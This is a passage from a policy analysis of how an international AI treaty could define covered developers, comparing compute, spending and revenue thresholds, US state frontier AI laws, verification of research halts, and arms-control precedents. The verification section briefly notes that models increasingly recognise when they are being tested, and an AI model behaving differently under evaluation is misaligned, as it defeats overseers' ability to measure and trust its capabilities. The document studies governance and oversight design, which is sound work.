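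Bullock and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, point out that training compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and that such layers of proxies tend to drift from their purpose. Spending adds another layer, since money raises capability only through the chips or talent it buys. Bullock and colleagues also note that the final text of SB 1047 let a regulator update the compute threshold but fixed a $100 million cost test that only another statute could change. Treaties are usually harder to amend than statutes, so a treaty's spending figure would be better placed in an annex that a technical body can revise.

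### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws that combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. Each law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of the duties apply only if the developer's yearly revenue is also above $500 million. Many of the duties concern how the company manages risk as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe such combinations as a sensible intermediate step, though one that keeps some of the drawbacks of a compute threshold.

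| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits a year later |
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations | The same | The same |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | The same | The same |
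| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes the California test. According to the law firm ZwillGen, all frontier developers in California, including smaller ones, must publish a basic report when they release a new model or substantially change an old one.

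The three states reached the same revenue test by bargaining. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that the bill's sponsors raised the figure from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped independent audits, to answer opponents. New York first chose a spending test, which covered developers that had put more than $100 million into compute, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amendment replaced it with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains. (Some later summaries still give the $100 million test as New York law.)

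A revenue test is easy to apply, because companies already have to count their revenue, but it measures only sales. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no sales would not be a large frontier developer in any of the three states, even if it had trained the world's largest model. The sample wording from Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover it.

Fines of this size are also unlikely to deter anyone, because $3 million is 0.6% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that could owe it. The audits may matter more. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

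The laws may not all survive. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and his administration strongly opposed laws like the one in Illinois. New York's amended law makes the state's Department of Financial Services responsible for writing and enforcing rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department already supervises banks and insurers, so New York has in effect accepted the comparison with banking.

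### Passing a treaty's duties to companies

A treaty that regulates developers would define which developers are covered and list their duties. Each party's law would have to give a regulator the power to enter premises and demand documents. Each party would also send an international body a list of its covered developers and let that body review the regulator's work.

The definition has to give the same result in different economies. Salaries and building costs are generally lower in China than in California, so $1 billion buys more research there. Google trains models on its own chips, and a government could lend a laboratory its machines for free, so a developer may spend far less than the market cost of its research. SB 1047 addressed the second problem by valuing compute at the average market price of renting it.

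Parties to a treaty could accept each other's laws as equivalent without requiring identical wording. Illinois does something similar with federal law. It lets a developer comply by following a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent, and a developer that then breaks the federal law has also broken the Illinois one. Under a treaty, somebody would have to judge whether the national laws were equivalent and whether anyone enforced them.

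*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international organisation that would certify states instead of companies. A state would earn its certificate by showing that its rules and its regulator meet a common standard. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified states, and would refuse to export chips and other inputs to them. Belfield's chip agreement works the same way, but access to chips is the only reward.

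The model comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and the United States restricts flights by airlines from countries whose oversight falls short. Under a similar system for AI, Chinese officials would inspect Chinese laboratories and American officials would inspect American ones. The international body would see mostly procedures and records, so it would learn few company secrets. This would ease the trade-off between transparency and security that defeated many earlier inspection schemes.

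The drawback is that every state depends on the other states' regulators. Aviation shows how that can fail. Most countries accepted the American certification of Boeing's 737 MAX, although the US regulator had delegated much of the work to Boeing, and two crashes killed 346 people. A government that sees its leading AI developer as a national champion has at least as much reason to be lenient as the US had with Boeing.

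The trade penalty is also very broad. A customs officer would have no way to tell whether engineers had used an uncertified model to help design a car's brakes. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a narrower version in which developers must register their most advanced models with a country's government before selling them in that country. Commercial buyers would face penalties if they bought a model, or a service based on one, without checking its registration. A foreign developer would then have to register to reach the market, and the government could stop sales quickly by suspending the registration.

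Registration would put the most pressure on developers that want foreign customers, and very little on a laboratory that keeps its best model for its own use or a company that publishes its model's parameters and doesn't depend on sales. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for internal use should have to check its registration.

### Deciding whose activity it is

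A treaty that regulates developers must define which entities count as one developer. The standard legal approach to subsidiaries is to count affiliated companies together. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own, and defines an affiliate as anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition. Under a treaty with this rule, a company that divided $1.2 billion of research equally among three subsidiaries would still be covered, because the three amounts would be added together.

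Joint ventures are harder, because sometimes no single owner controls them. Suppose two developers spend $600 million each and own equal halves of a venture that spends $900 million, which neither controls. All three stay below $1 billion, although together they spend $2.1 billion. Adding half of the venture's spending to each owner's total would bring both owners to $1.05 billion. Large minority stakes, such as those that Microsoft and Amazon have held in AI developers, also raise the question of whether to count spending by a company that the owner doesn't control.

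Regulators can't apply any of these rules unless they know who owns each developer. The version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate sent to the House would require private developers to name everyone who holds at least 5% of the company or held that much in the previous five years. A treaty could require the same list and extend it to joint ventures.

A spin-off could avoid the heavier duties in the three state laws for a year or more, whatever it was training, because their revenue test is based on the previous year. If a parent company gives a research division to its shareholders as a separate business, the two may no longer be under common control, and the new business has no revenue from the previous year. A treaty could close that gap by applying its rules for a few years to any business that takes over a covered developer's models, code or chips.

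A team that leaves a developer may take nothing that a regulator can trace. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which now has more than half as much compute as OpenAI. A rule that applied to them from the first day would have covered a few people with a new company and no model. It would also have restricted people's freedom to change jobs, which California protects by refusing to enforce most non-compete agreements. One compromise is to require a short notice to the regulator when people with certain kinds of knowledge start an AI company, and nothing more until the company passes the trigger.

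When a developer rents data centres abroad, two states may have a claim to jurisdiction. If a Chinese developer trains a model in Malaysia, Chinese law can bind the company, but only Malaysia can let an inspector into the building. The treaty could make the home state responsible for the developer's conduct and the host state responsible for giving inspectors access. If the host state is not a party to the treaty, inspectors might be able to check only the developer's contracts and logs. A state should also treat whoever controls the training as the developer, even if a local shell company runs it. Otherwise developers will register shell companies wherever the rules are weakest, as shipowners do with their ships.

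The last gap is development by the state itself. In the Illinois senate's version, a "person" is an individual or a nongovernmental organisation, so a government laboratory can't count as a frontier developer. A treaty that only required states to regulate their companies would leave the same gap, and each party could move its riskiest work into a ministry. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by binding states directly as well as requiring them to regulate everyone else.

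Common control is also hard to apply to state-owned organizations. If the Chinese state controls a bank, an oil company and a small university laboratory, a literal reading makes them all affiliates, so the laboratory would meet any revenue threshold. Under EU merger law, regulators consider whether a state-owned business can make decisions independently of other state companies. A treaty could use the same test, although outsiders will often find the answer hard to check.

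### Why companies can't simply make the pact themselves

Competition law is an obstacle to replacing a treaty with a contract among the dozen or so frontier developers, even though a contract might be quicker. The law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The EU's founding treaties go further and explicitly prohibit agreements that limit "technical development", a description that fits a pact to slow down AI.

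Good intentions are little defence under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price, although the society argued that such competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers would at least be agreeing to more safety, and an American court might weigh the benefits of their pact against its effect on competition. But a company's lawyers would be reluctant to test this in court.

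The risk of breaking competition law depends on what the companies agree to do. Agreeing on a common format for safety tests carries fairly little risk, but agreeing to delay their next models or divide up the permitted compute is risky. Courts will not enforce a contract that breaks competition law, which limits Barrett's point that companies, unlike states, can make their cooperation enforceable by contract.

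A treaty largely removes the antitrust problem, because a company that slows down on a government's orders isn't colluding with anyone. Governments could also protect a private pact without a treaty. In the United States, Congress could pass an exemption, or the president could use the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for taking part in government-approved voluntary agreements. Either route would help a pact among American companies, but one that included DeepSeek or Mistral would need similar protection elsewhere.

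### Checking what an organisation does

Compliance is easiest to check when an organisation must follow a written plan and hardest when it must stop certain research. A treaty that aims at a halt may need to impose both duties, since better algorithms would otherwise erode any limit on compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) is the fullest study of how to check that research has stopped. Scher is also the lead author of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement. The paper lists 28 possible mechanisms, of which twelve apply to declared "high-risk organisations", eight to covert projects and five to the use of declared chips. The other three would keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

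Existing developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would count as high-risk organisations because they have the expertise and resources to break the rules. They could keep serving their existing models but not continue research on frontier capabilities. Scher's paper leaves open which research a treaty should ban. That is a large gap, because inspectors can't detect violations until someone defines the banned research, and a method for running models more cheaply may also help to train better ones.

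Declarations are the easiest measure to start with. A developer would register its research plans in advance and keep records of code changes, experiments and meetings, which inspectors could request. Several employees from different divisions would also regularly sign statements that no banned research was under way. American law similarly requires chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their company's accounts, and they can go to prison for certifying false ones. Scher concedes that signed statements would do little against a highly competent adversary, but they make it harder for anyone to claim later that they misunderstood the rules.

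Auditors would then compare the declarations with what the organisation does. They could work inside it full time, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. To protect trade secrets, an AI tool could check all of the organisation's code and report to human inspectors only whether something broke the rules. Inspectors would still need to know that the tool had received all the code and that nobody had manipulated it.

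In Illinois, auditors will check whether a developer has met the law's requirements, which include following its own safety framework. They don't have to judge whether that framework is good enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation would add that judgment and never delegate it to private firms. It wants government examiners to supervise developers as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks, partly because it sees no healthy market of private verifiers yet. Illinois will need such verifiers by 2028.

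Interviews and whistleblowers matter most when the records are false. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff, and Scher suggests that an official from the researcher's own country could oversee each interview to prevent abuse. For whistleblowers, the paper cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who informs on a government might also need asylum for themselves and their family.

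Illinois protects a narrower group. In the senate's version, a "covered employee" is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who notices an undeclared training run may not qualify, though other whistleblower laws might protect them. A treaty would have to protect everyone who could see a violation, including the technicians who install the chips.

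How well this works depends heavily on how many people know. If 200 people each have an independent 0.5% chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If AI systems do most of the work and only 20 people know, it falls to under 10%. Both inputs are guesses, and the real figures are probably lower because people choose colleagues they trust. Scher expects AI to do much or all of AI research by the time a treaty takes effect, which would leave secret chips as the main thing to look for. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants developers to report every quarter on how far they have automated their research. Under a treaty, those reports would also show how quickly the number of people able to report a secret project was falling.

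Inspectors could also test an organisation's models regularly, since an improvement without an approved explanation would suggest that someone had broken the rules. But developers can't yet reliably predict how a change in training will affect a model's abilities, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. So a surprising result would justify an investigation but could not prove a violation.

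Some of these methods would be hard to accept in a free society. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' devices, secure workplaces without phones, polygraphs and sting operations. The paper warns that governments could use such tools to repress political opposition or suppress legitimate research. These risks strengthen the case for focusing on organisations more than any other consideration does, because monitoring a dozen companies threatens fewer people's freedom than monitoring everyone who can write machine-learning code.

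### Newcomers, reorganisations and secret programmes

A spending trigger can miss a small company with a very good idea. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP behind DeepSeek's R1 would cost about $6 million, or 0.6% of a $1 billion trigger. Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the algorithmic advances used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A regulator would not find a group using so few chips by looking at company accounts.

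One reply is that the final training run is a small part of what a developer spends. It also pays for staff, failed experiments and chips, so a company with a $6 million model may have a budget many times larger. Ideas that work on eight chips often fail at larger scale, and some of the most important advances show their full value only in large runs. A newcomer that wants to reach the frontier will therefore usually have to spend more, which makes it easier to detect. There could still be exceptions, so a treaty could require only a short declaration from companies far below the main trigger. Even a tiny reduction in risk would justify this requirement at the costs estimated earlier.

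Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about a world in which models well behind the frontier are dangerous. A separate company-based regime might work if only a manageable number of firms could build such models, but they doubt this would last. They admit they have no good answer if the models become cheap enough for many more developers to build, and recommend investing heavily in defences for critical infrastructure. In that case, a treaty on frontier developers would still cover the most advanced risks, but most of the danger would lie outside it.

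A treaty could also name the companies it binds, which would be simple but would encourage them to reorganise to avoid it. The United States has met this problem with its Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. Listed companies could buy through unlisted subsidiaries, so in September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. The extension was hard to sustain politically, and the department suspended it for a year that November as part of a trade truce with China.

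A general test with an affiliate rule works better than a list of names. Courts and regulators already know how to look past formal company structures, for example when they decide whether several employers are really one, or who controls a bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that there are so few frontier developers that an attempt to hide one would be obvious. This argument is convincing when the developer's home government wants to enforce the rules. If that government is helping to hide the developer, foreign inspectors will have to work out the ownership for themselves.

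The hardest case for this kind of treaty is a secret state programme, which has no revenue or shareholders and perhaps no name. Scher ranks secret data centres as the most difficult challenge. The treaty can make such a programme illegal, but company audits won't find it. Inspectors could ask for short-notice access to a suspicious site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its parties request this kind of inspection, and the inspected state can't refuse, but no state has used that power.

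Intelligence agencies would have to supply most of the leads, sometimes by noticing what is missing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. Several well-known AI researchers leaving their jobs for no obvious reason might be a similar clue.

Defectors can reveal much more, but often too late. Western governments learned the true scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, fourteen years after the convention banning such weapons took effect. If the AI frontier were frozen, a secret programme that began four to eight months behind it could catch up in less than a year.

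## The same case under both units, and designs that combine them

Arms control negotiators also had to choose what to count. Rivals were then free to build whatever was not counted, and they often did.

### What four arms control agreements counted

The 1972 SALT I agreement limited launchers, meaning missile silos on land and launch tubes on submarines. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the limits as 1,054 silos and 710 tubes for the United States, and 1,618 silos and 950 tubes for the Soviet Union. Each side could count silos by satellite, which made launchers a convenient unit. But the agreement left out bombers and didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile.

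Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1989* lists 1,710 American missile launchers in both 1972 and 1979, but the warheads on them rose from 4,028 to 7,232. Soviet missile warheads tripled, from 2,005 to 6,003, while Soviet launchers increased by about a sixth.

SALT I didn't start this growth, since American missile warheads had already doubled between 1970 and 1972. According to the Wilson Center's *Diverting the Arms Race*, Nixon and Kissinger wanted an agreement but were counting on multiple warheads to restore American superiority, and they misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would have its own. Negotiators are unlikely to close a loophole that one side plans to use. A government whose developers lead in algorithms might likewise favour a limit on compute, because it would leave that lead unrestricted.

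Counting launchers also did not show either side how accurate the other's missiles were. American intelligence thought that improved Soviet missiles would typically miss by 220 to 280 metres. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) uses Soviet records to show that Soviet planners put the figure at 350 to 400 metres. American intelligence therefore concluded about ten years too early that the Soviet Union could destroy most American silos, and fear of such an attack helped to justify the American build-up of the 1980s. Under a compute limit, inspectors could similarly count every chip a rival owned and still have to guess how efficiently its developers used them.

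The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each country's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), also limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit the number of cruisers.

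By 1927 the five navies had built or were building 25 cruisers of a new, heavily armed type. Time magazine counted 14 in Britain, four in Japan, three in France, and two each in Italy and the United States. *Treaty Cruiser*, a history on the website GlobalSecurity.org, describes the treaty's maximum as also being a minimum, presumably because no admiral wanted a weaker ship than the rules allowed. A compute threshold could likewise lead developers to train models just below it.

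The naval powers failed to close the gap at Geneva in 1927. In 1930 they agreed in London to limit heavy cruisers to 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan, according to Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history blog. The limit came eight years late and allowed about twice as many ships as the three navies had in 1927, when Time counted 20 of the new cruisers, though the two categories may not match exactly.

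The IAEA counts nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity, roughly what a state would need for a bomb, is 8 kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency aims to notice if that much goes missing, within about a month for material that could go straight into a weapon. It doesn't limit how much material a state may own or use for civilian purposes. Japan legally keeps more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium at home, over a thousand significant quantities.

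Governments could use a compute threshold in the same way, to decide how many missing chips inspectors must be able to detect and how quickly. But the compute needed to build a dangerous model could fall every year, whereas the plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and has changed little since the 1940s. (Critics think the 8-kilogram threshold is too high, since the Nagasaki bomb used about six.)

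The Biological Weapons Convention relies on a test of purpose rather than a numerical threshold. It bans biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This test doesn't go out of date, because it covers pathogens that nobody had thought of in 1972. But it doesn't restrict any laboratory with a plausible peaceful explanation, and an inspector can't settle a dispute about intent by measurement. Ball and Ramakrishnan also define covered AI research partly by the developer's aim, which they sensibly pair with a spending figure.

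### One invented case

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, where one unit is what 1% of today's chips can do in three months. Ten developers and 102 other users share them.

| Holder | Number | Units each | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | 5 | 9 | 45 |
| Small developers | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Large users for other purposes | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Medium users for other purposes | 9 | 2 | 18 |
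| Small users for other purposes | 90 | 0.1 | 9 |

Training a dangerous model takes 6 units today, so only the five large developers can do it. Three of the other users have enough chips, but they use them for things like advertising systems and employ nobody who could train a frontier model. A year later, better algorithms have cut the requirement to 2 units, and the five small developers can train one too.

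One possible treaty lists the five large developers. Another applies to any training run that uses at least 6 units of compute. Today both treaties bind the same five companies. A year later, the list still covers 45 of the 55 units of compute that developers use (82%), but both treaties miss the same five small developers, which are half of those able to build the dangerous model.

Lowering the threshold to 2 units brings all ten developers under the rules. But inspectors have to check everyone with enough compute for a dangerous run, to confirm that nobody else is training a model in secret. That means checking eight holders at 6 units, three of them harmless, and 22 holders at 2 units, 12 of them harmless.

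Adding the five small developers to the list would avoid the extra inspections, if somebody noticed them in time and their home states agreed. A sixth small developer that nobody had heard of would still not be covered. A spending trigger would cover developers automatically, but it would also have to fall, because if a dangerous run needs a third as much compute, a developer can afford one on a much smaller budget.

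If efficiency keeps tripling every year, the compute threshold has to fall to 0.67 units in the second year, 0.22 in the third and 0.07 in the fourth. The number of holders to inspect stays at 22 until the fourth year, when it jumps to 112 because even the smallest users have enough compute to reach the threshold. Real chips are spread more smoothly, so the inspection burden would grow more steadily.

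A small developer can act before the algorithms improve by training for longer. With 2 units of compute every three months, it could start a 6-unit run today and finish in nine months. A rule that counts the total operations in a run would cover that run, but a rule based on cluster size would not, and neither would the list of large developers.

The case may also be too pessimistic about the small developers, because it assumes they learn the better algorithms immediately. If the large developers keep their methods secret, the small ones will need more than a year, perhaps roughly four to eight months more, which is how far followers trail the frontier now.

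### Renting out idle compute

Suppose the first treaty halts training at the five listed developers, and half of their compute, 22.5 units, falls idle. The owners would like to rent it out. Each small developer has 2 units and needs 4 more for a dangerous run, so all five could rent enough at the same time, using 20 of the idle units. They could then replace the five developers the treaty stopped, a year earlier than they could have managed alone.

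After the efficiency gain, a start-up that owns no chips could rent the 2 units it needs. The idle compute would be enough for 11 such start-ups, none of which existed when the negotiators wrote their list.

The 6-unit threshold would apply to the tenants from the first day, as long as either the data centre or the developer is in a member state. This is the clearest advantage of regulating compute in this case.

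The naval powers dealt with a similar problem in their 1922 treaty. Under the text published in Foreign Relations of the United States, a member could build a warship for an outsider only if the ship met the size and gun limits that applied to members' own ships. The member had to tell the others when it signed the contract and when it laid the keel. It also could not give or sell any of its own warships to a foreign navy.

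A treaty on developers could copy these rules. Operators of data centres in member states would refuse to run any training job for an outsider that a member's own developer could not legally run. They would also report large rentals when they signed the contract, before training began.

| | List of five developers | Compute threshold fixed at 6 | Compute threshold lowered to 2 after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
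| Developers it binds | The five large ones | The five large ones, plus anyone who rents enough for a 6-unit run | All ten, plus anyone who rents enough for a 2-unit run |
| Burden on others | None | Checks on 3 harmless users | Checks on 12 harmless users |
| What inspectors verify | Research, records and models at five companies | The use of 63 units at 8 holders | The use of 91 units at 22 holders |
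| How the rule ages | Misses five capable developers after a year | Misses the same five after a year | Holds only if the threshold keeps falling, and reaches 112 holders in year four |
| Where activity moves | Small developers, start-ups and rented chips | Runs just below 6 units, or one run split into several | Hidden or scattered chips, and states outside the treaty |

### Matching the design to the duty

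A treaty can use both units, and the best way to combine them depends on what the treaty requires.

Reporting is the easiest duty to design for. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on defining frontier AI, recommend that governments start with it while testing methods mature. They describe two ways to decide who must report. A regulator can set a high compute threshold and use other criteria, such as test scores or the number of users, to bring in more models, or it can set a low threshold and let companies exempt themselves, much as American copyright law protects websites that remove infringing material on request.

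The low threshold looks better for a reporting duty. In the invented case, all 22 holders of 2 units or more would file a report, and the 12 harmless ones would only have to declare what their chips do. Nobody would need to inspect all 22 sites. Barnett, who argues for much stricter limits, concedes that comprehensive monitoring of training runs may not directly apply to a regime based mainly on reporting.

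Experts disagree about whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield expects it to rise, so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. Toner and Fist also prefer a definition that changes as the field advances, because they want governments to see new capabilities as they appear. Barnett wants the threshold to fall as smaller runs become dangerous. They disagree mostly about the threshold's purpose, and a treaty could include both a rising threshold and a falling one.

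The simplest threshold that rises over time is a relative one, set as a fraction of the largest run. It works for requiring reports on the leaders' newest models, but not for a cap or a halt. Suppose it covers every run at least a third as large as the biggest one. Today the biggest possible run takes 9 units of compute, so the threshold is 3 and the small developers are exempt. If everyone's compute triples in a year, the threshold rises to 9 units. Each small developer then has 6 units, enough for three dangerous runs at once, and is still exempt.

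Safety duties are better placed on developers, with a compute threshold determining which developers must meet them. Combining the two also makes the threshold harder to avoid. Toner and Fist compare this kind of avoidance to American banking, where institutions must report transactions above $10,000 and customers split large payments to stay below the limit. A developer could similarly split a 6-unit run into three runs of 2 units, each continuing to train the same model. If the rule adds up all the training that a developer and its affiliates do on a model and its successors, splitting the run does not reduce the total counted toward the threshold.

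Belfield would introduce safety duties in stages. Developers would first notify the government before a large training run, then submit a structured argument that the run is safe, as the builders of nuclear power plants do, and eventually wait for permission. With each stage, the duty becomes more like a cap, and it matters more to know that no developer has skipped the process. Barnett argues that steering or slowing AI development takes largely the same monitoring as halting it. This is right for rivals who demand strong proof from each other, but allies might accept audits of each other's developers without inspecting every data centre.

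Duties on data-centre owners help with every other design, because owners can see a large job even if they have never heard of the customer. The conditional treaty from Scholefield and colleagues already requires owners to check who their customers are and report usage. Toner and Fist would also have the biggest customers state how they plan to use the compute, and Belfield would add a requirement to give notice of large jobs that American-owned data centres run for foreign customers.

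Owners can't do this alone, though. A small developer could rent 2 units from each of two owners and add its own 2, for a total of 6, but each owner would see only the 2 it rented out. The owners would have to report to one regulator, or to regulators that share data, and someone would have to add up each customer's total. Toner and Fist also warn that heavy duties could push developers towards older or more scattered chips, which are harder to monitor. Light duties on very large customers seem a reasonable compromise for reporting and safety rules, but a cap would need stricter duties.

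A cap has to use compute, and it needs restrictions on research to keep better algorithms from eroding it. Barnett thinks that without those restrictions, governments could probably restrain progress for only a few months.

The invented case gives a rough idea of what those restrictions could buy. Let R be the compute a dangerous run needs today divided by the compute a small developer has, g the yearly gain in efficiency, and h the yearly growth of the developer's own compute. The developer comes within reach after

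ln R / ln(g × h)

years. Here R is 3.

| Yearly efficiency gain, g | If the developer's compute stays the same | If it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1 year | 0.6 years |
| 1.5 times | 2.7 years | 1 year |
| 1.2 times | 6 years | 1.3 years |

If research restrictions cut the annual efficiency gain from 3x to 1.5x, the small developers need 2.7 years instead of one. But if their compute also doubles every year, they again need only one year, and even almost perfect control of research adds only a few months. A cap therefore needs limits on both research and small developers' new chips. The treaty with the cheapest inspections binds only the largest developers and includes neither limit.

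A halt needs everything that a cap needs, and it should also name today's leading developers and control what happens to the compute it leaves idle. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run. This shows the auditor only whether a chip is in use, which isn't enough to distinguish training from serving customers but could be enough for chips that are supposed to be idle.

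Governments would also want to know how a cap or a halt ends. None of the treaties that Finke surveyed sets out conditions under which the whole agreement lapses. He would raise the compute limit in steps as agreed conditions are met, and a very high limit would amount to ending the treaty. But a fixed limit also becomes less restrictive over time without any decision to raise it. Members who want to keep the restrictions constant would therefore have to secure agreement on a lower limit every year, while those who want to relax them would only have to block the change.
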